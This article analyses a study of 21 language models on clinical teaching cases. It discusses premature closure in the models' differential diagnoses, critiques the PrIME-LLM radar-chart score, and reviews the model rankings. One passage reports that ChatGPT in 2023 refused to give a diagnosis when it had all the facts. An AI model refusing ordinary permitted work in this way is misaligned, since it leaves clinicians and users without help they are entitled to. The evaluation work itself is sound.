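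The team could answer some of these questions without running the models again. If each case has one differential question, the students have already marked about 1,800 differential answers. Rao and colleagues could count how many left out the patient's actual illness, how many left out another potentially fatal condition, and how many only added an unlikely condition. The first two counts would be far more informative about the danger to patients than the 80% figure.

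## Why was the early list harder than the final diagnosis?

Even with partial credit, the models scored about 21 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis than on the early list. Rao and colleagues think this gap comes from how the models reason. The wording of the question and the answer key probably account for a good part of it too.

### Settling on an answer too early

Rao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to LLMs settling on one answer too soon, whereas doctors keep several open. They add that tests that reward only the correct final answer may reinforce this habit.

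Doctors call this fault premature closure. *CLIMB* (2026), a test of how well chatbots diagnose patients with several illnesses at once, defines it as a failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) gives a clear example. Models in that study could request one piece of information at a time before giving a diagnosis, but one requested nothing and diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia. The patient had acute leukaemia, which a routine blood count would have revealed, and the model had even been told in its instructions that the test was about blood diseases.

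Doctors also settle on a diagnosis too early. *CLIMB* cites a 2005 study of diagnostic errors in internal medicine, in which this mistake, called premature closure, was the most common cognitive factor. Rao and colleagues are therefore partly contrasting the models with an ideal of how doctors reason.

The researchers in the Boston study asked the models every question in turn, so the models could not end a case early. Closing too soon could only show up as a list that was too short. The claim that models settle on a single answer, taken literally, doesn't fit the scores from a similar test. If every differential question has at least two correct conditions, a model that always picked one could find at most half of them. The three models that Chai and Zomorrodi tested on the Manual's cases found 62% to 72% of the correct conditions, so they must often have kept several. The weaker claim that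 the lists were too short could still be right.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) is about a different problem. It uses "premature closure" for any answer a model gives when it should have asked for more information, held back or sent the patient to a doctor. Handler and colleagues removed the correct option from exam questions and told five leading models that they could decline to answer. On one set of questions, the models still picked a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time. This is good evidence that models answer too readily. But the paper also treats it as an error when Grok 3 gives a detailed differential diagnosis to a patient with unexplained hand tremors, while the Boston team wanted models to produce good lists of possible conditions. A high rate of premature closure in the Handler study therefore does not confirm the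 Boston finding.

### The same gap in two other studies

In Rao and colleagues' 2023 test, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, showed a similar gap. It scored about 60% on the differential diagnosis and 77% on the final diagnosis. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 54% to 67% and 68% to 86%, but they do not overlap. The gap also appeared within most of the individual cases, so it was not caused by a few unusual ones.

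However, the stage of the case explained little of why some questions were harder. Question type, age, gender and urgency together accounted for only about 8% of the variation in ChatGPT's accuracy. ChatGPT scored highest on the case of a man with testicular cancer (83.8%) and lowest on that of a woman with a phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour that usually grows in the adrenal gland (55.9%). Rao and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT might do better on common diseases, but two cases are weak evidence for that.

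Some of the 2023 errors also don't look like premature closure. On several questions about the differential or the final diagnosis, ChatGPT lost marks for refusing to give a diagnosis at all, which is close to the opposite of settling too early. On some questions about tests and treatment, it lost marks for recommending too much.

The three models in Chai and Zomorrodi's test, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's open model Llama 3.3, scored higher on both kinds of question. The higher differential scores are not good evidence of progress, because the 2023 rule for partial credit penalised wrong additions to a list and the later study's rule ignored them.

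The later models' 97% to 98% on the final diagnosis is not comparable with ChatGPT's score either. Chai and Zomorrodi gave their models the correct answers to earlier questions, so the models had an expert's list of the remaining possibilities when they had to name the illness. ChatGPT had to work from its own list, which was often wrong. The extra help may explain part of the 20-point difference between the studies, though newer models would probably have done better anyway. In both studies, scores were still lower on the early list than on the final diagnosis, whether or not mistakes carried forward.

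### How much the question itself explains

Treatment questions also have several right answers but come after the diagnosis, so they help show how much of the gap comes from having to find more than one.

In Chai and Zomorrodi's test, the models already had the correct diagnosis when they chose treatments. At their best settings, they found 74% to 82% of the correct treatments, only 10 to 12 points better than their scores on the differential and 15 to 23 points worse than on the final diagnosis. For each of the three models, more than half of the gap between the differential and final diagnosis scores remained even with no uncertainty about the illness.

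The same comparison gives a lower figure for the Boston study. Rao and colleagues found that accuracy on management questions was about 13 points higher than on the differential and 8 points lower than on the final diagnosis, and those 8 points are a little over a third of the 21-point gap. These estimates are rough, because choosing a treatment takes different knowledge from making a diagnosis, but having several answers to find could explain between a third and two thirds of the gap. That leaves a substantial part for the explanation the Boston team prefers.

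The phrase "cannot be excluded" also makes the early list harder, because it doesn't specify how unlikely a condition must be before it comes off the list. Suppose two doctors agree that a breathless patient has a 60% chance of pneumonia, 25% of heart failure, 10% of a clot in the lung, 4% of a heart attack and 1% of something rarer. If one doctor keeps anything above 5% and the other keeps anything above 2%, the first lists three conditions and the second lists four, so at most one of them can match the answer key.

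An LLM will keep too few conditions if it interprets the question as asking which ones are likely, and nearly all of them if it takes "cannot be excluded" literally, since few illnesses are impossible before any tests. Neither mistake would show that its probability estimates were wrong.

Experts also differ on how long a list should be. In Healthcare Innovation's *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis*, Succi described an emergency patient with shortness of breath as having "one to five plausible diagnoses". *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues, 2024) examined 75 published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, where Succi works. The doctors who discussed those cases offered about 17 diagnoses each on average. The cases were unusually difficult and were discussed in a teaching format, which encourages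 long lists. An emergency doctor choosing the next blood test needs a shorter list, and it is unclear from the Manual's question which kind to give.

The answer key also depends on judgment, and a second group of experts might have made different choices. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three classes of heart risk. Their agreement with the reference answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That task is different, and the Manual's teaching cases are probably clearer, but the result shows how far individual clinicians can depart from one key, even with only three choices. *ER-Reason* (2025), a test built from real emergency department notes, allowed for such disagreement by having two senior doctors judge each step independently and a third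 settle their differences.

This kind of disagreement should matter more at the start of a case. Before a CT scan, doctors can reasonably differ over whether a torn muscle is still worth listing as a possible diagnosis, but once the scan shows a kidney stone, they have little left to disagree about.

### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

The most helpful data would show whether the failed lists were too short or too long, and whether several doctors answering the same questions would agree with the Manual.

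| If the main cause is | The models' failed lists would mostly | Doctors answering the same questions would |
|---|---|---|
| Settling too early | Leave out conditions that are on the key | Match the key much more often than the models |
| Several right answers to find | Contain a few scattered errors, both missing and extra | Also fail many lists, even when they know the illness well |
| No stated threshold | Be consistently too long or consistently too short for a given model | Agree on the likely conditions and split over the unlikely ones |
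| A key that reflects a few experts' judgment | Depart from the key where other doctors do too | Agree with one another against the key on some options |

The article by Rao and colleagues contains neither kind of data. More than one of these causes may well have contributed, in proportions that differ by model.

Chai and Zomorrodi's models left out 28% to 38% of the correct conditions, which fits the idea that LLMs settle too early. But the models may have added just as many wrong conditions, which the scoring would not show.

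Their more elaborate prompts included three worked examples from the Manual's cases. These should have helped if the main problem was that the models didn't know the Manual's threshold for listing a condition. But Llama 3.3's score on the differential changed by less than three points, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro missed markedly more of the correct conditions than before. Chai and Zomorrodi suspect that forcing a model through a rigid series of steps can override approaches that worked better. These results look more like premature closure than a misunderstanding about the threshold, although three examples may be too few to teach a threshold, and the models may also have dropped some wrong conditions.

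LLMs can write long lists of diagnoses. On the 75 hospital cases, Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave about 15 diagnoses on average, slightly fewer than the doctors, and GPT-3.5 gave 30. These are old models, and a long list can still be a bad one. But if newer models produce short lists for the Manual's cases, it is probably not because they can't generate more than one diagnosis.

A simple experiment could show whether a model was overconfident or just set a high threshold for listing a condition. Researchers could ask it for the probability of each condition, then ask it to list every condition above, say, 2%. If the lists became much more accurate, the wording of the original question was the problem. If the model gave a real possibility almost no chance, it misjudged the patient.

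### How models respond to new evidence

Other researchers have tested more directly whether LLMs handle uncertainty badly. One method is the script concordance test, which medical educators have used for decades. A question might describe a breathless patient with a suspected clot, then add that the oxygen reading is normal. The test-taker judges how much more or less likely this makes the clot, and examiners compare the answer with those of a panel of experts. The test avoids two of the problems with the Manual's question, because there is no list to complete and the score does not depend on a single expert's opinion.

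*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* describes a set of 750 such questions from ten collections, with results from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (doctors who have finished that training). PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the version published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, which covered ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1%. The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

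The models' errors matter more here than their ranking. According to PcMED Project, the models too often chose the extreme answers, and they failed to recognise when a new fact should change nothing. This is stronger evidence for the Boston team's view of how LLMs reason than the team's own data, because experienced doctors answered the same kind of question and did better. But the test is narrow, and *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls it a "deliberately constrained proxy", since rating one new fact is not the same as reasoning about a whole patient.

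In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) cut 1,050 published case reports into about 26 pieces of information each and showed them to models one piece at a time. After each piece, a model could wait for more or choose one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. In every case, the evidence eventually became strong enough to single out the right diagnosis. The nine models answered before that point in 25% to 99% of cases.

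When Feng and colleagues made the models wait for sufficient evidence, accuracy rose by 30 to 48 percentage points in the cases where a model had answered too soon. This fits the idea that the models often had the medical knowledge but used it too early. The result calls for caution because three AI models, rather than doctors, decided when the evidence was sufficient. No doctors did the task either, so nobody knows how often a person reading the same fragments would have jumped to a conclusion.

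When Feng and colleagues turned on an extended reasoning mode in seven of the models, the rate of early answers rose to between 94% and almost 100%. The accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* also suggests, based on the script concordance results, that training models to reason step by step may lead them to commit to an answer too soon.

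The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. The best performer on the script concordance test, o3, is a reasoning model. Rao and colleagues found reasoning models about 4 points more accurate than the others across all question types, although they left optional reasoning settings off. Longer reasoning may help when a model has to answer immediately, but hurt when it has to decide whether to answer.

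A model's earlier answers can also bias its later ones. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked models to estimate the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within a day. When the researchers made the breathing measurements worse or better, their main model nearly always moved its estimate in the right direction. But when they kept the measurements fixed and changed only the earlier estimate they supplied, from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by an average of 26 percentage points. This is relevant to the Boston study because a model's first list stayed in the conversation for the rest of the case. However, the models Zeng and Zhang tested were fairly small, and the main one was barely better than chance at predicting which patients would need a ventilator, so a leading model may depend less on its previous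 answer.

Nadkarni and Omar, in *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, compared models with people on the same cases. They wrote short cases in which a common illness was the most probable answer, then added one vivid detail that pointed to a rarer one. Without the detail, the models chose the intended diagnosis 91% of the time, and a group of 47 doctors and medical students did so 86% of the time. With the detail, the models switched to the rarer illness in 85% of cases, and the doctors and students in 28%. Three of the strongest models switched in 59% of cases.

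One of the examples shows why this difference is hard to interpret. A 22-year-old man has had fever, cough and aching muscles for five days, and the added detail is that he returned from Nigeria about a week ago. Nadkarni and Omar count an ordinary respiratory infection as correct and malaria as the error. Their answer is defensible, because the question asked for the most probable diagnosis. But most doctors would test him for malaria straight away, because missing it could kill him, and malaria would be a correct answer on a list of conditions that "cannot be excluded". The models may have given too much weight to one detail, or they may have given the safest answer for the patient.

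### Is the weakness built into the technology?

Succi went further than the article, telling Healthcare Innovation that he believes the weakness is an inherent limit of LLM architecture. He said he had expected the models to be better by now. He argued that LLMs predict patterns and that "to predict patterns, you need to have as much information as possible". He compared the problem to hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs make with confidence, which he thinks developers can reduce but never remove.

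The group made a similar argument in 2023, when Rao and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT "lacks reasoning capacity" because it produces an answer by finding the next most likely word or phrase. Their evidence was that it sometimes recommended futile care, refused to diagnose when it had all the facts and got drug doses wrong. Those failures are real, but they could have come from the basic design, the training or the particular version of ChatGPT.

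Succi is right that a diagnosis is harder to make with less information, but this is true for doctors too, and it explains the low scores on the differential less well than it seems to. The models had to decide which conditions the early findings left open, not guess the final diagnosis. A perfect reasoner could make that decision correctly at any stage. Less information should make the correct list longer and therefore harder to get entirely right, but that is a different problem from being unable to see a pattern. Succi also said that LLMs are poor at getting information, but the study did not test this because the researchers supplied all the information.

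The weakness varies widely among models built on the same basic design and can change with instructions, which suggests that the architecture does not set the limit. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the smallest Qwen3 model answered too early in 99% of cases, while one four times its size did so in 35%. The larger and newer models, however, often kept waiting when they had enough evidence. When Nadkarni and Omar told the three strongest models to prioritize common causes and the whole picture, the share of misled answers across their full set of 100 cases fell from 51% to 26%.

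Some instructions don't work. A warning that the earlier estimate might be wrong slightly increased the average error of Zeng and Zhang's main model, and a safety prompt still left Handler and colleagues' models choosing a wrong option almost half the time. The tendency to commit too early is persistent and may be very hard to train away. But results that change this much with the model and the instructions are poor evidence of a fixed limit. Such a limit is also hard to reconcile with the *Science* study described by epocrates, in which the model's advantage over doctors was greatest at triage, when information was scarcest.

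Succi does not seem to think the limit is permanent. In the same interview with Healthcare Innovation, he said the technology "may get there in five to 20 years". He may have meant a different kind of AI, but if he meant better LLMs, he too expects training and engineering to overcome much of the problem.

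## How is the PrIME-LLM score calculated, and what does it add?

PrIME-LLM (Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs) is the study's summary score for a whole case, and it is based on the area of a shape. School geometry is enough to show that the argument for using area mostly fails. Succi told Medical Economics that a plain average can hide a model that is very weak in one respect, and that an area-based score rewards balance instead. Mass General Brigham made the same claim in its press release.

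### From five accuracies to one number

The PrIME-LLM score is based on a radar chart with five equally spaced axes running out from the centre. Each axis shows the model's partial-credit accuracy on one kind of question, from 0 at the centre to 1 at the rim. The caption in Rao and colleagues lists the axes as differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous. Joining the five points makes a five-sided shape, and the score is its area divided by the area for a model that got everything right. Each model went through the cases three times and has a score for each run.

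The paper's main text defines the score only in words, but the formula follows from the geometry. Lines from the centre cut the shape into five triangles. Neighbouring axes are 72° apart, so a triangle between two accuracies *a* and *b* has an area of ½ × *a* × *b* × sin 72°. For a perfect model, each triangle has an area of ½ × sin 72°. The constants cancel, which leaves:

score = (D × T + T × F + F × M + M × Q + Q × D) ÷ 5

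D, T, F, M and Q are the accuracies on differential diagnosis, testing, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous questions. The score is the average of the products of neighbouring accuracies. *Spie charts for quantifying treatment effectiveness and safety* (Daly, Mbuagbaw and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula with four axes to compare medical treatments.

### Why the scores spread out more than the accuracies

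If a model has the same accuracy *a* on every kind of question, each product is *a*², and so is the score. The score is therefore not the percentage of questions a model answered correctly. The models' mean scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, which would correspond to uniform accuracies of 80% and about 88%.

A model that was 85% accurate on every type of task would have a PrIME-LLM score of only 0.72, so a score well below a model's accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect a weakness in one area. This is easy to miss when the two figures appear side by side. Peter Attia MD gives the scores as percentages, 64% to 78%, next to plain accuracies of 81% to 90%, and attributes much of the drop to poor results on differential diagnosis.

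Rao and colleagues argue that the score separates the models better than accuracy does. The accuracies spanned 9 percentage points and the scores spanned 14. Squaring the lowest and highest accuracies, 0.81 and 0.90, gives 0.66 and 0.81, a range of 15 points. The comparison is slightly rough, because overall accuracy counts every question equally while the score counts every kind of question equally. But squaring alone is enough to produce the wider spread, so differences in balance aren't needed to explain it.

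The results for reasoning models fit this too. In the study's regressions, they scored 4 points higher than other models on accuracy and 7 points higher on PrIME-LLM. Near 85% accuracy, squaring turns each point of difference into about 1.7 points (2 × 0.85), so a 4-point lead becomes about 6.8 points.

Squaring widens the spread between the models' scores, but it also widens the random differences between runs by the same factor, so it doesn't make the models easier to tell apart.

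### Does uneven performance lower the score?

The worked examples below are not from the paper, but they use its definition of the score.

A hypothetical model has accuracies of 75% on differential diagnosis, 80% on testing, 95% on final diagnosis, 85% on management and 88% on miscellaneous questions, which is close to the pattern the study found. The five products are 0.600, 0.760, 0.808, 0.748 and 0.660, and their average is 0.715. The model's mean accuracy is 84.6%. A perfectly balanced model with the same mean would score the square of that, 0.716, which is less than 0.001 higher despite the first model's 20-point gap between differential and final diagnosis.

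A much larger imbalance also lowers the score only slightly. Peter Attia MD describes a model that averages 85% despite getting only 50% in one domain, and says the gap would lower its PrIME-LLM score more than its average. If the other four accuracies are equal, they must each be 93.75%, and the model scores 0.715. A model with 85% in every domain scores 0.7225, which is less than 0.01 higher. The uneven model scores the same as one with about 84.5% in every domain, though few doctors would consider those two equally safe.

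The penalty is small because the formula multiplies small deviations together. If *m* is the mean accuracy, the score equals *m*² plus the average product of neighbouring deviations from *m*. Two deviations of 0.1 have a product of only 0.01, and positive and negative products partly cancel.

The product is negative and lowers the score when a weak stage sits next to a strong one, but it is positive and raises the score when two weak stages sit next to each other. An uneven model can therefore score higher than an even one with the same mean. For example, a model with 50% on two neighbouring stages and 100% on the other three has a mean of 80% and scores 0.65, while a model with 80% on every stage scores 0.64.

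The formula also gives developers no particular reason to work on a model's weakest stage. For the first model, raising differential accuracy from 75% to 85% would add 0.034 to the score, while raising management accuracy from 85% to 95% would add 0.037. The gain depends only on the accuracies of the two neighbouring stages, not on how weak the improved stage was. A score that rewarded balance would give the larger gain for improving the differential.

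### The order of the axes

If the chart's axes are reordered so that the two 50% results are not next to each other, the same model scores 0.60 instead of 0.65.

This is a known problem with radar charts. Porter and Niksiar (2018) used them in *Multidimensional mechanics* to compare materials such as bone and spider silk. They give the number of distinct orders for *N* axes as (*N* − 1)! ÷ 2, which is 12 for five axes. Their solution was to try every order and keep the one with the largest total area, which at least gives other researchers a rule to follow. *The Shape of Relations to Come*, which applies the charts to human behaviour, also warns that the area depends on an order that is sometimes arbitrary.

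Daly and colleagues show that the order of the axes can change a ranking. They compared 13 dietary oils and fats by their effects on four blood fats. Safflower oil came fourth with the axes in one order and sixth in another. With only three axes, the order doesn't affect the ranking, because each axis is next to both of the others.

The order in the Boston study is natural because it follows the course of a visit. But it puts differential diagnosis next to testing, the two stages where Rao and colleagues found the models most consistently weak, and weaknesses lower the score least when they are side by side on the chart. The miscellaneous questions fall between management and the differential only because the chart is circular, so the last category has to sit next to the first.

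The order probably made little difference to the published scores. The accuracies in the first example would give scores between 0.712 and 0.717 in all 12 orders. A difference that small might swap two nearly tied models, but it would not move a weak model to the top. The order would matter more for systems with very uneven abilities, which the score is meant to help identify.

### A rank correlation of 0.98

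Rao and colleagues also compared the models' ranking by PrIME-LLM score with their ranking by plain accuracy. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.98, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. With 21 models, this means that a typical model's position differed by about one place between the two rankings.

The paper cites this figure to support its statement that "raw accuracy obscures important differences in multidimensional reasoning", but it is much better evidence for the opposite view. If accuracy had been hiding serious weaknesses that the new score revealed, some models should have dropped well down the list, and hardly any moved. The new ranking therefore adds almost nothing to what the accuracy ranking already showed about which model was better.

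The rankings may agree because these models all have similar strengths and weaknesses, so any sensible summary would put them in much the same order. The correlation alone therefore can't show that the score would be useless for other systems. But the formula gives little reason to expect it to be useful for them, since even a 50% result in one domain lowers the score by less than a point.

### What the authors can fairly say for it

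PrIME-LLM improves on overall accuracy in one way, by giving each of the five kinds of question an equal place on the chart. Overall accuracy depends on how many questions of each kind are in the Manual, and few of them are about the differential. With PrIME-LLM, a model can't make up for a poor early list just by answering a large number of follow-up questions correctly. Rao and colleagues justify the equal treatment by saying that sound diagnosis takes skill throughout the process, and that every stage is required in the Manual. The improvement doesn't depend on using the area, because a plain average of the five accuracies would achieve the same thing.

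A drawback of equal weighting is that the miscellaneous questions count as much as the final diagnosis. Like the failure rate, the score also treats dangerous and trivial mistakes alike. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes a test by Ismail and colleagues that weighted its 184 marking criteria by importance. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential to safety, so an unweighted score could have made them look good.

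Rao and colleagues also want a measure that other researchers can use. The method works for any test with at least three kinds of task, with one axis for each, and they hope it will help track newer models and systems with added tools. A single number is convenient for this. The OECD, which publishes many composite indexes of government policy, says such indexes are much easier to interpret than a long set of separate indicators, but that users often misinterpret them because it is unclear how they were built. PrIME-LLM is clearer than many because its definition fits in a sentence, but readers still need to know that the scale is squared.

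### Simpler ways to show a weak stage

An obvious alternative is the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five accuracies multiplied together. Their order makes no difference, and a model with 80% accuracy on all five gets 0.80, which is easier to understand than 0.64. Uneven accuracies always pull the score below the ordinary average. The United Nations switched to the geometric mean for its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the aim was to stop treating the three as perfect substitutes for one another.

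An even simpler option is to report the weakest stage. The table compares these measures for five invented models, with accuracies in the order of the study's chart:

| Accuracy on the five kinds of question (%) | Plain average | PrIME-LLM | Geometric mean | Weakest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50, 50, 100, 100, 100 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
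| 50, 100, 50, 100, 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 0, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 75, 80, 95, 85, 88 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The fourth model gets nothing right on differential diagnosis, yet its PrIME-LLM score is 0.60, not far below the lowest score in the study. Its geometric mean is zero, which may be too harsh for some purposes but is the expected result for a measure designed to expose a missing skill.

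For the last model, the one most like those in the study, the geometric mean barely differs from the plain average because none of the accuracies is low enough to pull it down much. Only the weakest-stage figure shows the problem that Rao and colleagues consider most important. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* reports the weakest component directly, so readers can understand the result without a new index. It reports that differential reasoning was the weakest component for all 32 models tested, and that the average gap between it and diagnostic accuracy was 23 points.

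Daly and colleagues recommend a spie chart instead, which gives each result its own slice of a circle. The order of the slices doesn't affect the area, and researchers can make an important slice wider. But the spie chart would make the problem of balance worse. With equal slices, the area is the average of the squared results, so uneven results always score higher than even ones with the same average. The model with two results of 50% would score 0.70, against 0.64 for the even one. In the comparison of oils, safflower oil came first on the equally weighted spie chart despite being the worst of all 13 for one of the four blood fats.

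They also warn against combining benefits and harms into any single number. One psoriasis drug, ixekizumab, came second on a chart that combined effectiveness and safety, although it was among the drugs patients most often stopped taking because of side effects. They suggest plotting the two separately. For the Boston study, that would mean publishing the accuracies for differential and final diagnosis side by side, and perhaps leaving out the combined score.

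### Has anyone else adopted it?

By late 2026, no outside group seems to have used the PrIME-LLM formula on another test or checked whether higher scores go with better patient care. The scores were stable across the three runs, so the measure is repeatable on these cases, but that doesn't show whether it measures the right thing.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), a marking scheme from King's College London, comes closest to adopting PrIME-LLM. It cites PrIME-LLM as one of the sources for its section on diagnostic reasoning and uses the idea of following a case in stages, but not the area formula. The scheme mainly produces a profile of separate scores, with the option of an overall score that is an ordinary average. It also includes a safety flag for serious errors, such as recommending a drug the patient must not have, which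 a high overall score cannot cancel. This addresses hidden weaknesses much more directly than a polygon does, though nobody has yet tested how consistently doctors would apply the scheme.

*AIPatient Arena* (2026), which tests models in whole consultations, also averages its scores, with weights, across eight dimensions. A radar chart of those dimensions would have 2,520 possible axis orders.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Five Leading Large Language Models*, a later medical study, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) also rank LLMs by the area of a radar chart. They scored patient leaflets about infertility on six measures, three for content and three for readability. The top model's area was 11,594 and the bottom model's was 5,556, which makes the top model look more than twice as good. After taking square roots, the difference is about 44%. Lu and colleagues credit older engineering papers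 for the method and do not cite PrIME-LLM, so this is a separate use of the same idea, with the same distortion.

To show that PrIME-LLM is useful, researchers would need to find that it predicts an outside result, such as specialists' ratings of a model's work on real records, better than a plain average of the five accuracies does. The 21 models in the study are poorly suited to this comparison because the two measures rank them almost identically. Systems with very different strengths would suit it better, such as a hospital product whose search tool improves its choice of tests and treatments but not its first list of diagnoses.

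## Which models scored highest, and does the ranking still matter?

Grok 4, from xAI, had the study's highest PrIME-LLM score, 0.78. GPT-5 also scored 0.78 after rounding, according to Mass General Brigham, and four other models were in the leading group with them. Developers have since replaced all 21 models, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a chatbot now.

The table uses the paper's names for the models and gives the month each first became available, sometimes as a preview. The paper's main text gives few individual scores, and the rest are in a supplementary table.

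| Developer | Model | First available | Counted as a reasoning model | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | Near the bottom |
| OpenAI | GPT-o1 | December 2024 | Yes | Above GPT-4o |
| OpenAI | GPT-o1-Pro | December 2024 | Yes | Above GPT-4o |
| OpenAI | GPT-o3-Mini | January 2025 | Yes | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | Top group |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | Top group, 0.78 |
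| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | No | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 2024 | No | Lowest, by one passage |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Opus | November 2025 | Yes | Top group |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | No | Near the bottom |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | No | Lowest, by the abstract, 0.64 |
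| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | No | Near the bottom |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Yes | – |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | Yes | Top group |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.0 Flash | December 2025 | Yes | Top group |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | No | – |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Yes | – |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 2025 | No | Below Grok 4 |
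| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | Yes | Top group, 0.78 |

### First and last place

Rao and colleagues compared every pair of models with a Tukey test, which adjusts for the 210 comparisons among 21 models. Many of the differences within the top group were not statistically significant. Grok 4's score varied from 0.77 to 0.79 over its three runs, so a lead of about 0.01 over another model means very little. Grok 4 was clearly better than the models at the bottom, but the results don't clearly establish it as the best.

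Even the statistically significant differences apply only to these 29 cases. Each data point in the comparison was one complete run through the same cases, so the test accounts for chance variation in a model's answers but not in the choice of cases. A different set of 29 might well rank the top models differently.

The paper is inconsistent about which model came last. The abstract names Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the results section gives it a mean of 0.64, which is also the lowest score in the hospital's press release. Elsewhere in the results, Rao and colleagues write that Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest scores and was comparable only to GPT-4o and three early Gemini models. Gemini 1.5 Flash is more likely to have come last, since a specific score supports it, though the two may have been almost tied. Both were small, cheap models from 2024, so it matters little which was worse.

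Averages by developer are even less useful. HealthDay reports that the GPT models scored highest overall. Succi told Medical Economics that Grok and ChatGPT tended to be at the top when averaged across each family, but also said of the developers' models, "They were similar, to be honest." The differences between the five developers were not statistically significant, and the paper warns against using them to choose a model. The averages also depend on which models the team included. xAI had two models in the study, both from 2025, while three of Anthropic's five were from 2024.

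### How much better were the reasoning models?

The 11 reasoning models had a mean PrIME-LLM score of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the other 10. Because the score is roughly the square of accuracy, that lead is only 4 or 5 percentage points of accuracy. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than the 21-point gap between differential and final diagnosis questions.

The paper also reports a Cohen's *d* of 2.60, which makes the difference seem much larger. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. Here the spread was tiny, especially among the reasoning models, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 0.017 (calculated from the published standard error), so even a moderate difference produced a large *d*. Rao and colleagues call the effect size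 large in their results and the gains "modest but significant" in their discussion. The second description gives a better idea of what the difference might mean in practice.

The calculation also treats the three runs of each model as if they came from three different models. It compares 33 scores with 30, although the study had only 11 reasoning models and 10 others. Running Grok 4 again on the same cases shows how consistent its scores are but adds hardly any new information about reasoning models in general.

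This mistake affects the certainty of the result more than its size. The published 95% confidence interval, for a slightly corrected version of *d*, runs from 1.90 to 3.23. If *d* stayed at 2.60 but each model counted once, the interval would run from roughly 1.4 to 3.8. The reasoning models would still be clearly ahead. But even counting the 21 models as independent may overstate the evidence, because models from one developer often share training data and methods.

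The reasoning models were also newer. Nine of the 11 came out in 2025, compared with two of the other 10. Developers improved many things over that period, including the training data, and the study's regressions did not adjust for release date. Some of the advantage credited to reasoning may instead come from these other improvements.

GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, yet it reached the top group alongside five models that the study counted as reasoning models. A model could evidently do well on these cases without a special reasoning process.

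The best comparison in the study would be between DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek built R1 by giving the base version of V3 further training in reasoning, and it released the two within a month of each other. A large difference in their scores would be good evidence that reasoning helped, but the paper's main text doesn't compare them.

### The reasoning settings

Some of the models labeled "reasoning models" probably weren't using their reasoning mode, because Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off "to assess the base models only".

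That choice affected some models much more than others. GPT-o1, GPT-o1-Pro, GPT-o3-Mini, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4 have reasoning that users cannot switch off. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Gemini 3.0 models reason by default when a program calls them directly, as the researchers' software did. These nine models probably worked through intermediate steps during the test.

Anthropic offers an "extended thinking" mode for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus, but the user has to turn it on. Both models probably answered without it, even though the study counted them as reasoning models. The study did not count Grok 3 as a reasoning model, although its chatbot also had an optional reasoning mode. The paper does not list each model's settings, so this is an inference from how the developers offered the models at the time.

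If extended reasoning improves answers to these questions, the study ranked both Claude models too low and understated the average advantage of reasoning models. Claude 4.5 Opus still reached the top group and might have come first with extended thinking on.

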